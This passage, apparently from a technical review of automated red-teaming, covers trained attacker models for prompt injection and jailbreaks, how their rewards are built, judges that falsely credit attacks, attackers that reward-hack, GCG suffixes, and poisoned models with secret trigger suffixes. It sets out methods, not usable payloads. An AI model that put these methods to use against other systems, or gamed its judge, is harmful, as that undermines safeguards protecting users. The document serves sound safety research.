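R_style is used in multi-step training, where the attacker writes five attacks in a row for the same goal. After each attack, the attacker gets automatic feedback on whether it succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and a request for a different attack. R_example applies only to the first attack, and R_style only to the later ones. R_style is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attack, rescaled within the training batch. Each attack earns only its own reward, so the attacker has no incentive to use an early attempt to prepare a later one.

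Five attacks for the exercise goal will all be about exercise, and ordinary similarity would penalise them for it. Beutel and colleagues therefore try to remove the topic before comparing them:

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

Here φ(p) is the embedding of attack p, and P is a projection onto the space spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch. Subtracting the projection removes any part of φ(p) that is a combination of those embeddings. The remainder should mostly reflect how the attack makes its request. The separation is imperfect because the examples have their own style, and the subtraction removes some of that too.

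The reward multiplies its terms so that the attacker cannot offset a low score on one with high scores on the others. If a short first attack has a success reward of 0.8 and a similarity to the example of 0.9, its total reward is about 0.65. With a similarity of 0.6, the total is about 0.15, even though the attack worked equally well.

### Results for prompt injection

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, which might have made them refuse the task. They trained on 4,664 examples with injections in web pages. The test used 1,102 examples with held-out goals and injections in the results of function calls, the text that a program returns to the model. Each attacker wrote ten attacks per goal, and the judge scored them by the generated criteria. Beutel and colleagues trained each version three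 times, and the ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted with one example | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Single-step training | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step, ordinary similarity | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step, style similarity | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

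Higher diversity figures mean that the attacks were less alike. Training clearly made the attacks more effective without much loss of overall diversity, using the generated criteria as the only measure of success. No other training signal was available, so the researchers could not compare these attackers with the method of Perez and colleagues, which needs one classifier for all goals.

The case for multi-step training is weaker. Beutel and colleagues credit it with bringing diversity close to the untrained attacker's level, but the single-step attacker's average diversity was already close to that level. The gain in style diversity, from 0.56 to 0.62, is smaller than the variation between single-step runs. Better evidence is that multi-step attackers wrote more varied attacks as the series went on, while the single-step attacker did not. In the published samples, its tenth attack was usually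 a near copy of its first. The attacker trained on style similarity did change its wording, but often by adding slang or a chatty sign-off. An embedding model may score that as a new style, but a developer would learn little from it about the target's weaknesses.

### Unsafe content and the existing classifier

The same paper applies the method to jailbreaks, attacks that try to obtain replies which a safety policy forbids. Here the researchers wanted each attack to achieve its particular goal and also to violate a general policy, so they averaged two scores:

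R_success = 0.5 × P(yes) + 0.5 × moderation score

The moderation score comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, an existing classifier for harmful content. Half of the success reward therefore comes from the kind of evaluator that generated criteria were supposed to make unnecessary. The main test also used the Moderation API to measure success, with a threshold of 0.5.

Beutel and colleagues used 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. Because a general classifier was available, they could add two baselines. One followed Perez and colleagues in rewarding only the classifier's score, apart from the length penalty. The other added a curiosity reward, which penalises attacks that resemble those in earlier batches.

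| Attacker | Success rate (Moderation API) | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted with one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Classifier reward only | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Single-step training | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step, ordinary similarity | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
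| Multi-step, style similarity | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Multi-step training looks better here than it did for prompt injection. With style similarity, style diversity rose from 0.31 to 0.48, which is more than the variation between runs, but the success rate fell somewhat. That drop may not matter to a red team that can try repeatedly, since both the classifier-only attacker and the multi-step attackers reached 100% when only the best of the ten attacks for each goal was counted.

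These success rates don't measure whether the attacks achieved their goals. When Beutel and colleagues scored the attacks by the generated criteria, the success rate was 0.15 for single-step training and 0.03 for multi-step training. The curiosity baseline scored 0.01 and the classifier-only attacker 0. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit responses that the Moderation API would flag, regardless of the assigned goal. In one sample, the goal was to get the target to justify running somebody over, but the single-step attacker asked about an unrelated crime in a thriller.

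Averaging the two scores makes this a reasonable strategy for the attacker. A reply with a moderation score of 0.9 earns 0.45 even if it has nothing to do with the goal, and a trick that triggers the classifier works for all 5,000 goals, whereas each goal has its own criterion. The result is off-target credit, which is reward for an attack that missed its goal but produced something objectionable in another way. Beutel and colleagues mention the option of multiplying the scores, which would remove most of this credit but leave nearly every early attack with almost no reward. The even lower figure for multi-step training may also be because, after the first attack in a series, R_example no longer ties the attacker to its goal and R_style rewards it for moving away from what it has already written.

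Beutel and colleagues also retrained the jailbreak attacker with different combinations of reward terms removed. With the generated criteria but without R_example, the reward for staying close to the example, the attacker behaved much like the classifier-only baseline. Most of the gain in diversity came from R_example. These are single runs of an unstable method, but they agree with the scores by goal that the criteria added little when a general classifier supplied half of the reward. The attacker in the prompt-injection experiment had no general classifier to supply reward.

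Later researchers have tried to tie the reward more closely to the goal. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) also generate goals with criteria, and their judge is supposed to withhold credit if the target failed in an unrelated way. Judges still credit such failures. The team picked out 274 credited attacks whose recorded explanations looked suspicious, and one researcher confirmed by hand that none had achieved its goal. Padmakumar and colleagues replaced the single-question criterion with a rubric of several questions.

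## Rubrics written from a description of the goal

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA designed their rubric method for goals that have no detector yet. For example, a security team facing a newly discovered kind of attack might be able to describe the failure in a sentence but have no labelled examples.

Padmakumar and colleagues simulated this situation with garak, an open-source scanner for vulnerabilities in language models. Garak pairs sets of attack prompts, called probes, with detectors, programs that check the target's reply for a particular failure. For training, the researchers used only a short description of what each probe tries to elicit. They left out the prompts and the detectors so they could later test the attacker with detectors that hadn't been used to compute its rewards.

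### The pipeline

One of the training goals is to make the target produce Windows 10 product keys. Training on it works as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large general-purpose model, receives the description of the goal. It writes 100 specific examples of the goal and 20 ways to disguise a request for it, such as claiming an academic purpose.
2. The same model writes a rubric of five yes/no questions about the target's reply, worded so that "yes" means the attack achieved the goal.
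3. A program puts the goal, one example and one disguise into a template, which becomes the attacker's instruction.
4. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, writes an attack and a prediction of the target's reply.
5. The target answers the attack.
6. The judge reads the answer and applies the rubric.
7. The attacker receives −0.2 for malformed output, 0 for a failed attack or 1 for a success, and GRPO compares five attempts at the same instruction to update it.

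The training set had 36,220 instructions, so the attacker made about 181,000 attempts in each epoch, or pass through the set. That is more than four times the number of judgements people made for Casper and colleagues, so human labelling would be impractical.

Each rubric covers a whole goal, while Beutel and colleagues used a separate criterion for each request. If the instruction asked for an insult about somebody's cooking, a reply that insulted the user's intelligence would still earn the full reward. Few rubrics need to be written, since each one serves thousands of instructions, but the attacker earns no extra reward for following its assigned example. Padmakumar and colleagues report that the trained attacker usually followed the example and the disguise anyway, which kept its attacks varied.

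They do not explain how the judge's five answers become one verdict, which could matter a lot. Suppose that, after a failed attack, the judge wrongly answers "yes" to each question 10% of the time, independently of the others. If one "yes" counted as success, 41% of failed attacks would earn the reward. If success took three, just under 1% would, and if it took all five, 1 in 100,000. Real errors are not independent, because a judge that misreads a reply will probably misread it for several questions, so stricter rules would prevent fewer false rewards than these figures suggest. They could also deny reward to a real success if a question asked for something the goal didn't require. *Learning to Attack and Defend* multiplies the judge's scores on different criteria, so failing one criterion removes most of the reward.

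To choose a rubric writer, Padmakumar and colleagues tried GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B on past garak results. Each model wrote rubrics and then judged replies with them. The three agreed with garak's detectors about equally often, so the researchers picked Qwen3-235B for its licence. They don't report the agreement rate. A team with a new goal could not run this check, because it requires an existing detector for that goal.

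### Goals, targets and test sets

The paper lists 15 training goals. Most involve offensive language, such as insults, threats, slurs, bullying and sexual content. The exceptions are product keys and the harmless strings that people use to test antivirus software, along with a well-known type of jailbreak that tells the target to disregard its rules.

The six listed held-out goals all involve code or control characters:

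- malware;
- code that exploits Jinja, a template engine, to run commands on another machine;
- raw ANSI escape sequences, which a terminal may obey as commands instead of displaying as text;
- Python, Ruby or Rust code that imports packages which do not exist (one goal for each language).

An attacker that has mostly learned to elicit abuse must therefore elicit dangerous or faulty code, which is a demanding test of generalisation. But the experiment doesn't show whether a rubric for an unfamiliar harm is good enough to train on, because the training rubrics mostly covered familiar harms for which content-safety classifiers already exist. The researchers withheld those classifiers during training, and for the unfamiliar goals they used garak's detectors instead of rubrics.

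The test sets contained 1,000 instructions for the training goals and 29,400 for the held-out ones. The held-out set seems too large for six goals, since pairing every example with every disguise gives only 2,000 instructions per goal, or 12,000 in total. The paper also discusses a data-exfiltration goal missing from the list, so the held-out averages probably cover more than six goals.

Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against three targets: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B. They tested the attackers against the first two. The baseline, the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same detailed instructions, already produced many working attacks.

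### Results

| Attacker | ASR on training goals (rubrics, judged by Qwen3-235B) | ASR on held-out goals (garak detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Trained against Gemma, chosen by validation | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best checkpoint trained against Qwen3-8B | reported only goal by goal | 37.8% |

Training added 51 percentage points on the familiar goals but only 8.5 on the held-out goals for the checkpoint the researchers selected. They chose this checkpoint, a copy of the attacker saved during training, because it had the highest average ASR on 100 validation instructions. Those instructions covered only training goals and were scored with the rubrics.

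This procedure did not select the attacker that did better on new goals, which reached 37.8% but could be identified only from the held-out results. A team without detectors would have had only the validation scores to choose by, so 29.35% is the fairer estimate of what the method would have given them.

Every figure comes from a single training run. The large test set makes sampling error small, but a second run might have produced a noticeably different attacker, as sometimes happened when Beutel and colleagues repeated their runs.

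### How far to trust the 85%

The test on familiar goals used the same rubrics as training, so any failing the rubrics didn't cover would have gone unnoticed in both. But Gemma scored the selected attacker's attempts in training and Qwen3-235B scored them in the test, so the attacker is unlikely to have reached 85% just by exploiting Gemma's particular mistakes.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar change of judge to measure reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family scores the same replies as the training judge. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, since the gap would stay constant if one judge simply scored everything higher. Padmakumar and colleagues report only the larger judge's score, so it's unclear how often Gemma rewarded failed attacks.

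Work on ordinary question answering suggests that a judge scoring against rubrics could often be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge scoring the answers against rubrics. Three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

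Mahmoud and colleagues also compared possible judges before training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of the Qwen3-8B judge, wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria and 31% of the scientific ones. They also sorted the errors of their two training judges and found that the judges often accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer, or gave credit for covering the right general topic.

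These rates may overstate the problem for red teaming. Recognising an insult is easier than deciding whether an answer fully explains a drug interaction. The trained model in the medical experiment also wrote the text that the judge read, whereas an attacker can influence what the judge reads only through the target. That influence can still be fairly direct, because Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker often told the target in detail what form its reply should take.

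A stronger judge cannot make up for a rubric that omits something important. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, strong models that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while strong models without rubrics preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The product-key rubric could have a similar gap, since a judge of any size might answer "yes" to all five questions for a reply containing an invented string in the right format, unless one of the questions was about whether the key was genuine.

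Padmakumar and colleagues read samples from the multi-goal attacker and found no significant examples of reward hacking. Their earlier single-goal attackers, which trained directly on garak's detectors, had shown more of it. Reading samples is a good way to find crude tricks, but it's less likely to reveal fake keys that look real.

### Pattern-matching detectors and drifting goals

The held-out results are smaller but in one respect more convincing, because the detectors had no influence on training. Many of these detectors search for patterns in text, which makes them consistent but narrow. The malware detector only checks whether the reply contains code, because whether a script is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. Padmakumar and colleagues found replies in which the target refused the request but offered related code, which the detector could count as a success. The detector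 also missed real code, including some Python and all PowerShell, because it had no patterns for PowerShell.

The same detector scored the untrained attacker, so its errors would cancel out if they affected both attackers equally. I doubt they did. The trained attacker wrote longer and more specific requests, often naming the functions the code should contain, and such requests may elicit more code in general, including harmless code. Part of the improvement on malware could therefore be an improvement at getting the target to write code. The researchers would have preferred human evaluation, but judging these replies requires security expertise.

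On some held-out goals, both trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the generated instructions had drifted from the original goal. One such goal was to leak private data through an image link. When a chat application displays an image, it requests the image from a web address, and an attacker can arrange for that address to include the user's data. The detector checked for an image written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but the generated instructions did not make clear that the target had to produce one, so the attacks were related to the goal but could not score.

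These zeros reduce the average for every attacker, so the gain on the remaining held-out goals must exceed 8.5 points. They also reveal a weakness in the pipeline. An independent detector exposed the drift here, but in real use the only evaluator would be a rubric written by the same model from the same description. If the description was loose, the rubric might accept the drifted attacks, and the team would see a high ASR for a goal the attacks had not achieved. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend vetting the descriptions carefully. Having someone read a few of the generated examples for each goal before training would also help.

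An attacker can drift from its goal even when the instruction is accurate. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discourages this by reducing part of the reward when the attack's meaning moves away from the requested behaviour.

### The target as its own judge

Padmakumar and colleagues tried two judges in training, a standard Qwen3-8B and whichever model the attacker was targeting. They report that the target was generally the better judge, but they do not give separate figures or explain the difference.

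Only the runs against Gemma and Mixtral can show whether the target is a better judge than Qwen3-8B, because when Qwen3-8B is the target, the two judges are the same model. Gemma and Mixtral are both larger than Qwen3-8B, with about 12 billion and 140 billion parameters, so the target may have been the better judge only because it was bigger. To separate the effect of size from the effect of being the target, the researchers could have had Gemma judge Mixtral's replies and Mixtral judge Gemma's.

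Another possibility is that Qwen3-8B is a poor judge for this attacker. The attacker started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so the two may make the same mistakes about what counts as a successful attack. A judge from another model family would be less likely to share them.

Or the target may understand its own replies better than another model does. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for this in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, a study of attacks on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). After each failed attack, a critic explained why it failed and a separate attacker tried again. When the critic was the session that had just resisted the attack, 63.2% of the attacks eventually succeeded, compared with 57.3% when it was a fresh session of the same model. Programs checked the outcomes, so a lenient judge could not have inflated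 either figure.

However, this advantage depended on what remained in the target's session, and removing the target's reasoning reduced later success by 6 to 17 percentage points. Padmakumar and colleagues' judge applies a rubric to a finished reply, and they don't describe giving the judge the target's reasoning. Kang and colleagues also measured useful criticism, which is a different skill from giving accurate verdicts.

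A target used as judge may repeat its own mistakes. Suppose it recommends a nonexistent software package and then, as judge, fails to flag the error. The attack exposed a real weakness but scores 0, so if another attack in the group succeeds, GRPO makes this one less likely. The judge can also reward false successes. A target that invents a product key may later accept it as genuine, and the attacker then learns to elicit fabrications. The final test with Qwen3-235B could expose some of these false successes, but it could not reveal the attacks that the attacker had learned to stop writing.

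A judge may also favour its own text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges passed replies on criteria that the replies had failed. They divided each judge's error rate on its own replies by its error rate on replies from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a set of programming problems, where correctness can be checked by running the code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. The ratio for Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model stayed between 0.97 and 1.03 on all three benchmarks. That is reassuring about the selected attacker, whose judge was Gemma, but they did not test Qwen3-8B or Mixtral.

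In red teaming, self-preference would probably lower the reward. A "yes" on the rubric means that the target has failed, so a judge that favours its own replies would answer "no" too often and miss successful attacks. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on medical conversations was stronger for criteria that count against the model. A panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

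### Training length and the diversity reward

The researchers compared different numbers of epochs for the set-up that validation selected, with Gemma as target and judge. Success on the training goals was highest after three epochs, but on some held-out goals it peaked earlier. They suggest that the attacker may have begun to overfit after the first epoch, learning things about the training goals that do not carry over to others.

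The validation set contained only training goals, so the team could not use it to detect this. They could instead hold out two or three goals for validation, with rubrics as the evaluator. They would still need no detectors, and could stop training when success on the held-out goals began to fall. Each epoch took about 15 hours on two machines with eight high-end GPUs each, so stopping early would also save a good deal of computing time.

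The later epochs also give the attacker less to learn from, because more and more of the training time goes to goals it has already mastered. With five attempts per instruction and a success rate of 33.89%, about 13% of groups would have five identical outcomes and provide no signal. At a success rate of 85%, about 44% would. The true shares will differ, because success rates vary between goals and the training judge was not the test judge, but they still rise as the attacker improves.

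Training also made successful attacks slightly more alike than those of the untrained model. To counter this, Padmakumar and colleagues tried a diversity reward. They collected the attacks that the untrained Qwen3-8B had written for the training instructions, and gave the attacker a higher reward when its new attack was less similar to them, measured by average cosine similarity between embeddings. This pushes the attacker away from its starting point but doesn't compare the new attacks with each other, so an attacker that kept writing one unusual attack could still earn the diversity reward.

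With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, after one epoch, the diversity reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out ones. The successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's. In a three-epoch run with Gemma in both roles, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding, even on the training goals. The two runs differed in target, judge and length, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse and did not have the computing budget to investigate it.

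The sizes of the two rewards may have contributed. The success reward for the selected set-up is 1 in the main text but 0.2 in the appendix on diversity. This discrepancy would matter little in ordinary GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, but it matters much more once a diversity reward with equal weight is added. If that reward were 1 minus the average similarity, for example, an attack that reduced the similarity from 0.6 to 0.3 would gain 0.3, more than the 0.2 for a success. The attacker could then earn more by writing strange text than by attacking. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the appendix gives the same 0.2 for the run that worked.

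### Improving rubrics before training

Later research offers ways to find a rubric's gaps before a model trains on it. *RubricArmor* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, searches for replies that satisfy a rubric but fail to do the task properly. A separate check confirms that each reply is defective. The method then revises the rubric, verifies that the defective reply now scores lower, and repeats the search on the new version.

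A red team could adapt this by looking for harmless replies that get "yes" to all five questions. For the product-key rubric, a random string in the right format would be an obvious candidate. A person would have to confirm that the replies were harmless, but checking a few dozen replies per goal is far less work than judging 181,000 attacks.

Liu and colleagues keep generating new goals as the attacker improves, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues fixed theirs before training. The early goals are specific, to give the attacker plenty of guidance, and more abstract ones become available as it wins. The judge's mistakes therefore matter more, because credit for attacks that miss the goal can unlock harder goals too early. Liu and colleagues warn that the generator may also produce the misleading goal again. They suggest choosing goals partly by the rewards each has earned, to keep a variety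 of productive goals and avoid repeating misleading ones, but they have not tested this.

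## Rewards from the target model's own probabilities

A rubric has to cover every reply that would count as a success. A red team can avoid needing a rubric by writing one such reply before training starts and rewarding the attacker for raising the probability that the target assigns to that exact text. This method needs no judge, and the target doesn't have to generate a reply.

Call the chosen text y*. A language model's next-token probabilities also imply a probability for text that somebody else wrote. To score an attack x, a program feeds the target the attack followed by y*, reads off the probability of each token in y*, and adds up the logarithms:

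log p(y* | x) = Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose y* has three tokens and, after one attack, the target gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The whole text then has a probability of 0.04, and the reward is log 0.04 = −3.22. After a better attack, each token has a probability of 0.9, so the text has a probability of 0.729 and the reward is −0.32, close to the maximum of 0.

This reward still varies when every attack fails, so GRPO can learn from groups that a yes-or-no evaluator would score all 0. If eight attacks all draw refusals, one of them may still have raised the probability of y* from one in a billion to one in a million, and this reward would favour it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of sampling rare model behaviours, acknowledges this advantage but notes that someone must carefully design such a signal for each behaviour.

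Scores are comparable only between attacks with the same y*. A text of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, scores −5.27, lower than the −3.22 above even though every token is more probable. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares attacks on the same goal, but it can distort an average over goals of different lengths.

### From gradient search to trained attackers

Zou, Wang and colleagues popularized this kind of objective in 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their y* was an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They hoped that a model that started its response this way would go on to comply.

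Their algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix one token at a time. At each step, it uses the target's gradients to estimate which substitutions would make the opening more probable, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard configuration, in which the suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks and the search tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per request. The final suffix is usually gibberish that a filter can detect.

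A trained attacker does this work once, during training, and can then write an attack on a new request in seconds. It needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues introduced AdvPrompter, an early attacker of this kind, in 2024. Later researchers used it as a baseline and relied heavily on AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of 520 harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant reply.

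### Starting from the answer

AdvPrompter starts from a harmful request, whereas *Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a harmful answer, y*. The attacker writes a question and the first few sentences of an answer, and the target continues from there. The reward is log p(y* | question, opening) under the target, with the usual KL penalty. It requires no examples of good attacks to imitate and no labelled data for training an evaluator, neither of which Du and colleagues had.

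The attacker was Mistral-7b, and it trained for one epoch. Du and colleagues tested it on AdvBench and on harmful replies that GPT-4 had picked out of HH-Harmless, a dataset of conversations. The table shows the attack success rate with GPT-4o as judge, first for one attempt and then for at least one success in ten:

| Target | AdvBench, untrained attacker | AdvBench, trained | HH-Harmless, untrained attacker | HH-Harmless, trained |
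|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 43.3% / 87.5% | 62.5% / 98.1% | 42.2% / 81.6% | 28.6% / 73.5% |
| Vicuna-7b | 20.2% / 75.0% | 22.1% / 84.6% | 32.0% / 75.5% | 37.4% / 88.4% |
| Llama2-7b | 10.6% / 42.3% | 12.5% / 48.1% | 7.5% / 47.6% | 15.0% / 54.4% |
| Llama3-8b | 13.5% / 69.2% | 20.2% / 68.3% | 17.0% / 70.1% | 41.5% / 90.5% |

Much of the method's strength comes from supplying the start of an answer, not from the reward, because the attacker was already quite successful before training. Training helped most against Llama3-8b on HH-Harmless, but it made the attacker worse against Mistral-7b on the same data. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the single-attempt improvement against Vicuna-7b on the AdvBench test set, which amounts to two more successes out of 104 requests.

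The AdvBench results may be weaker because y* was only the agreeing opening of a reply, but in Atoxia it comes after several sentences of an answer. A target that was fully complying would probably continue with the next piece of information instead of announcing that it was about to help. HH-Harmless provides actual harmful replies, which are more sensible continuations, although the Mistral result shows that this was not enough to make training reliable.

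Du and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models with attackers trained against open models. The attacker trained against Llama2-7b succeeded against GPT-4o on 25.0% of AdvBench requests at the first attempt and on 61.5% within ten attempts, again as judged by GPT-4o. AdvPrompter succeeded on 3.8% and 14.4%. They do not report how the untrained attacker did against GPT-4o, but given the table above, it might have done nearly as well.

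### Comparing the target with a reference model

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* that the probability of an agreeing opening is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. Many of the attacks they examined on Vicuna-13b failed even though the target loss, −log p(y* | x), was below 0.3, which means the target gave the opening a probability of at least 74%.

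Their alternative measure, ReGap, uses two answers and two models. One answer, y⁻, is harmful, and the other, y⁺, is harmless. The models are the target π and a reference model π_ref, ideally the version of the target from before its safety training. The measure comes from the training formula in the first section, which balances reward against a KL penalty. The best possible model under that formula is

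π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Working backwards, log(π/π_ref) shows how strongly training encouraged an answer, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's value is subtracted from the other's:

ReGap(x) = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

A positive value means that, for this prompt, safety training favoured the harmless answer. A negative value means that it favoured the harmful one, which Xie and colleagues call reward misspecification. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities:

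| Prompt | Harmless answer: target, reference | Harmful answer: target, reference | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −2, −10 | −30, −20 | 8 − (−10) = 18 |
| Request with suffix | −12, −11 | −15, −19 | −1 − 4 = −5 |

In the second row, the target still assigns a higher probability to the harmless answer than to the harmful one, but by a smaller margin than the reference model does. ReGap therefore measures the effect of training at a particular prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether it predicts successful attacks.

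In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues used five models that had been poisoned during training to behave harmfully when a prompt included a secret suffix, different for each model. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts with no suffix, about 40% with another model's suffix, and nearly 99% with the model's own suffix.

The attacker, ReMiss, learns to write suffixes that lower ReGap. A search builds suffixes token by token, keeping candidates that have a low ReGap and read naturally according to the reference model. The attacker then trains on the best ones, and the cycle repeats. The harmful answers are the agreeing openings from AdvBench. The harmless answer is the target's own response to the unmodified request, so nobody has to write it.

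Xie and colleagues and Du and colleagues both used AdvPrompter's division of AdvBench into training and test requests, and both counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Their test results, again for one attempt and for ten, were:

| Target | AdvPrompter | ReMiss | Atoxia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 54.3% / 96.1% | 88.5% / 100% | 73.1% / 99.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 33.4% / 87.5% | 49.0% / 98.1% | 82.7% / 92.3% |
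| Llama2-7b | 1.0% / 7.7% | 4.8% / 10.6% | 18.3% / 41.4% |

ReMiss beat AdvPrompter throughout. This comparison is fairer than one with Atoxia because ReMiss and AdvPrompter only add a suffix to the request, while Atoxia also writes the start of the answer. Another version of AdvPrompter, which was warm-started, reached a 46.1% success rate within ten attempts on Llama2-7b, higher than either ReMiss or Atoxia.

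All these percentages come from a lenient evaluator, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, even if the reply is harmless. Atoxia's 82.7% on Vicuna-7b fell to 22.1% when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were toxic. ReMiss also beat AdvPrompter when language models judged the replies.

Xie and colleagues' main evidence for ReGap relied on the same keyword test. They measured how well ReGap and target loss each separated successful attacks on Vicuna-13b from failures, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. ReGap scored 0.97 and target loss 0.82. But they pooled attacks from ReMiss and AdvPrompter. ReMiss selects for a low ReGap and its attacks succeeded more often, so part of ReGap's advantage might come from identifying which attacker wrote the suffix. Computing AUROC separately for each attacker's suffixes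 would have shown whether it did.

A ReGap of zero also does not reliably separate successful attacks from failed ones for every model. On Llama2-7b, ReGap stayed positive for all the test requests even with the adversarial suffixes attached, yet some of those attacks succeeded.

The reference model seems necessary. When Xie and colleagues removed it and rewarded the attacker only for making the harmful answer more probable and the harmless one less probable, no attack on Llama2-7b succeeded. They suggest that the attacker over-optimised for making the harmless answer less probable, since there are many ways to make a particular refusal improbable without getting a harmful answer. The reference model does not have to be an exact match. With TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the attacker still reached a 10.6% success rate within ten attempts, although its success rate on the first attempt fell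 from 4.8% to zero.

### Inferring the prompt from the behaviour

Even if y* is a good description of the failure, there is a trivial way to make it probable, which is to include it in the prompt and ask the target to repeat it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a project involving the research organisation Transluce. Their attackers, which they call investigators, receive y* and try to infer what prompt might have led to it. By Bayes' rule:

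p(x | y*) ∝ p(y* | x) · p(x)

The first factor is the likelihood reward, and the second is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Suppose a bizarre prompt produces y* with probability 0.9 but has a probability of 10⁻¹² as ordinary text, while a more natural prompt produces y* with probability 0.01 and has a probability of 10⁻⁸. The natural prompt is then about 110 times more probable as an explanation of y*, and a developer can learn more from it about what might happen with real users.

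Training has three stages:

1. The researchers take prompts from an existing dataset, record the target's replies, and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. This teaches it to write prompts on the right subject.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each y*, and the researchers pair them up. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, then favours the prompt that makes y* more probable.
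3. They repeat the second stage with a penalty on prompts that earlier investigators would have written, which pushes each new investigator towards a different strategy. This is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, and the final attacker is a mixture of the investigators from every round.

The overall objective is

E[log p(y* | x)] + β₁ · H − β₂ · E[−log p(x)]

where H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, a measure of their variety, and the last term penalises unnatural text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best investigator samples prompts exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. But in the experiment where Li and colleagues give both values, they are 0.6 and 0.1. The best investigator then samples in proportion to p(y* | x)^1.67 · p(x)^0.17, which makes naturalness count for very little. In the example above, it would choose the bizarre prompt about 390 times as often as the natural one.

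So the link to Bayes' rule explains the method's origin better than it describes the prompts the method produces. A closer approximation might be hard to achieve. Xun and colleagues tested several ways of sampling a small model's rare replies in their natural proportions, and none was accurate and also used little compute. They kept the prompt fixed, which should make the task easier than searching for prompts.

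The first test used ordinary web text, with Llama-3.1 8B as both the target and the starting point for the investigator. DPO raised the average log-probability of y* from −1.229 to −0.922, but the entropy of the prompts fell from 0.897 to 0.400 as the investigator came to rely on repetition. The mixture from all rounds had an entropy of 1.432 and an average log-probability of −1.150, only slightly better than before DPO. However, the mixture's best prompt for each text was better on average than DPO's best.

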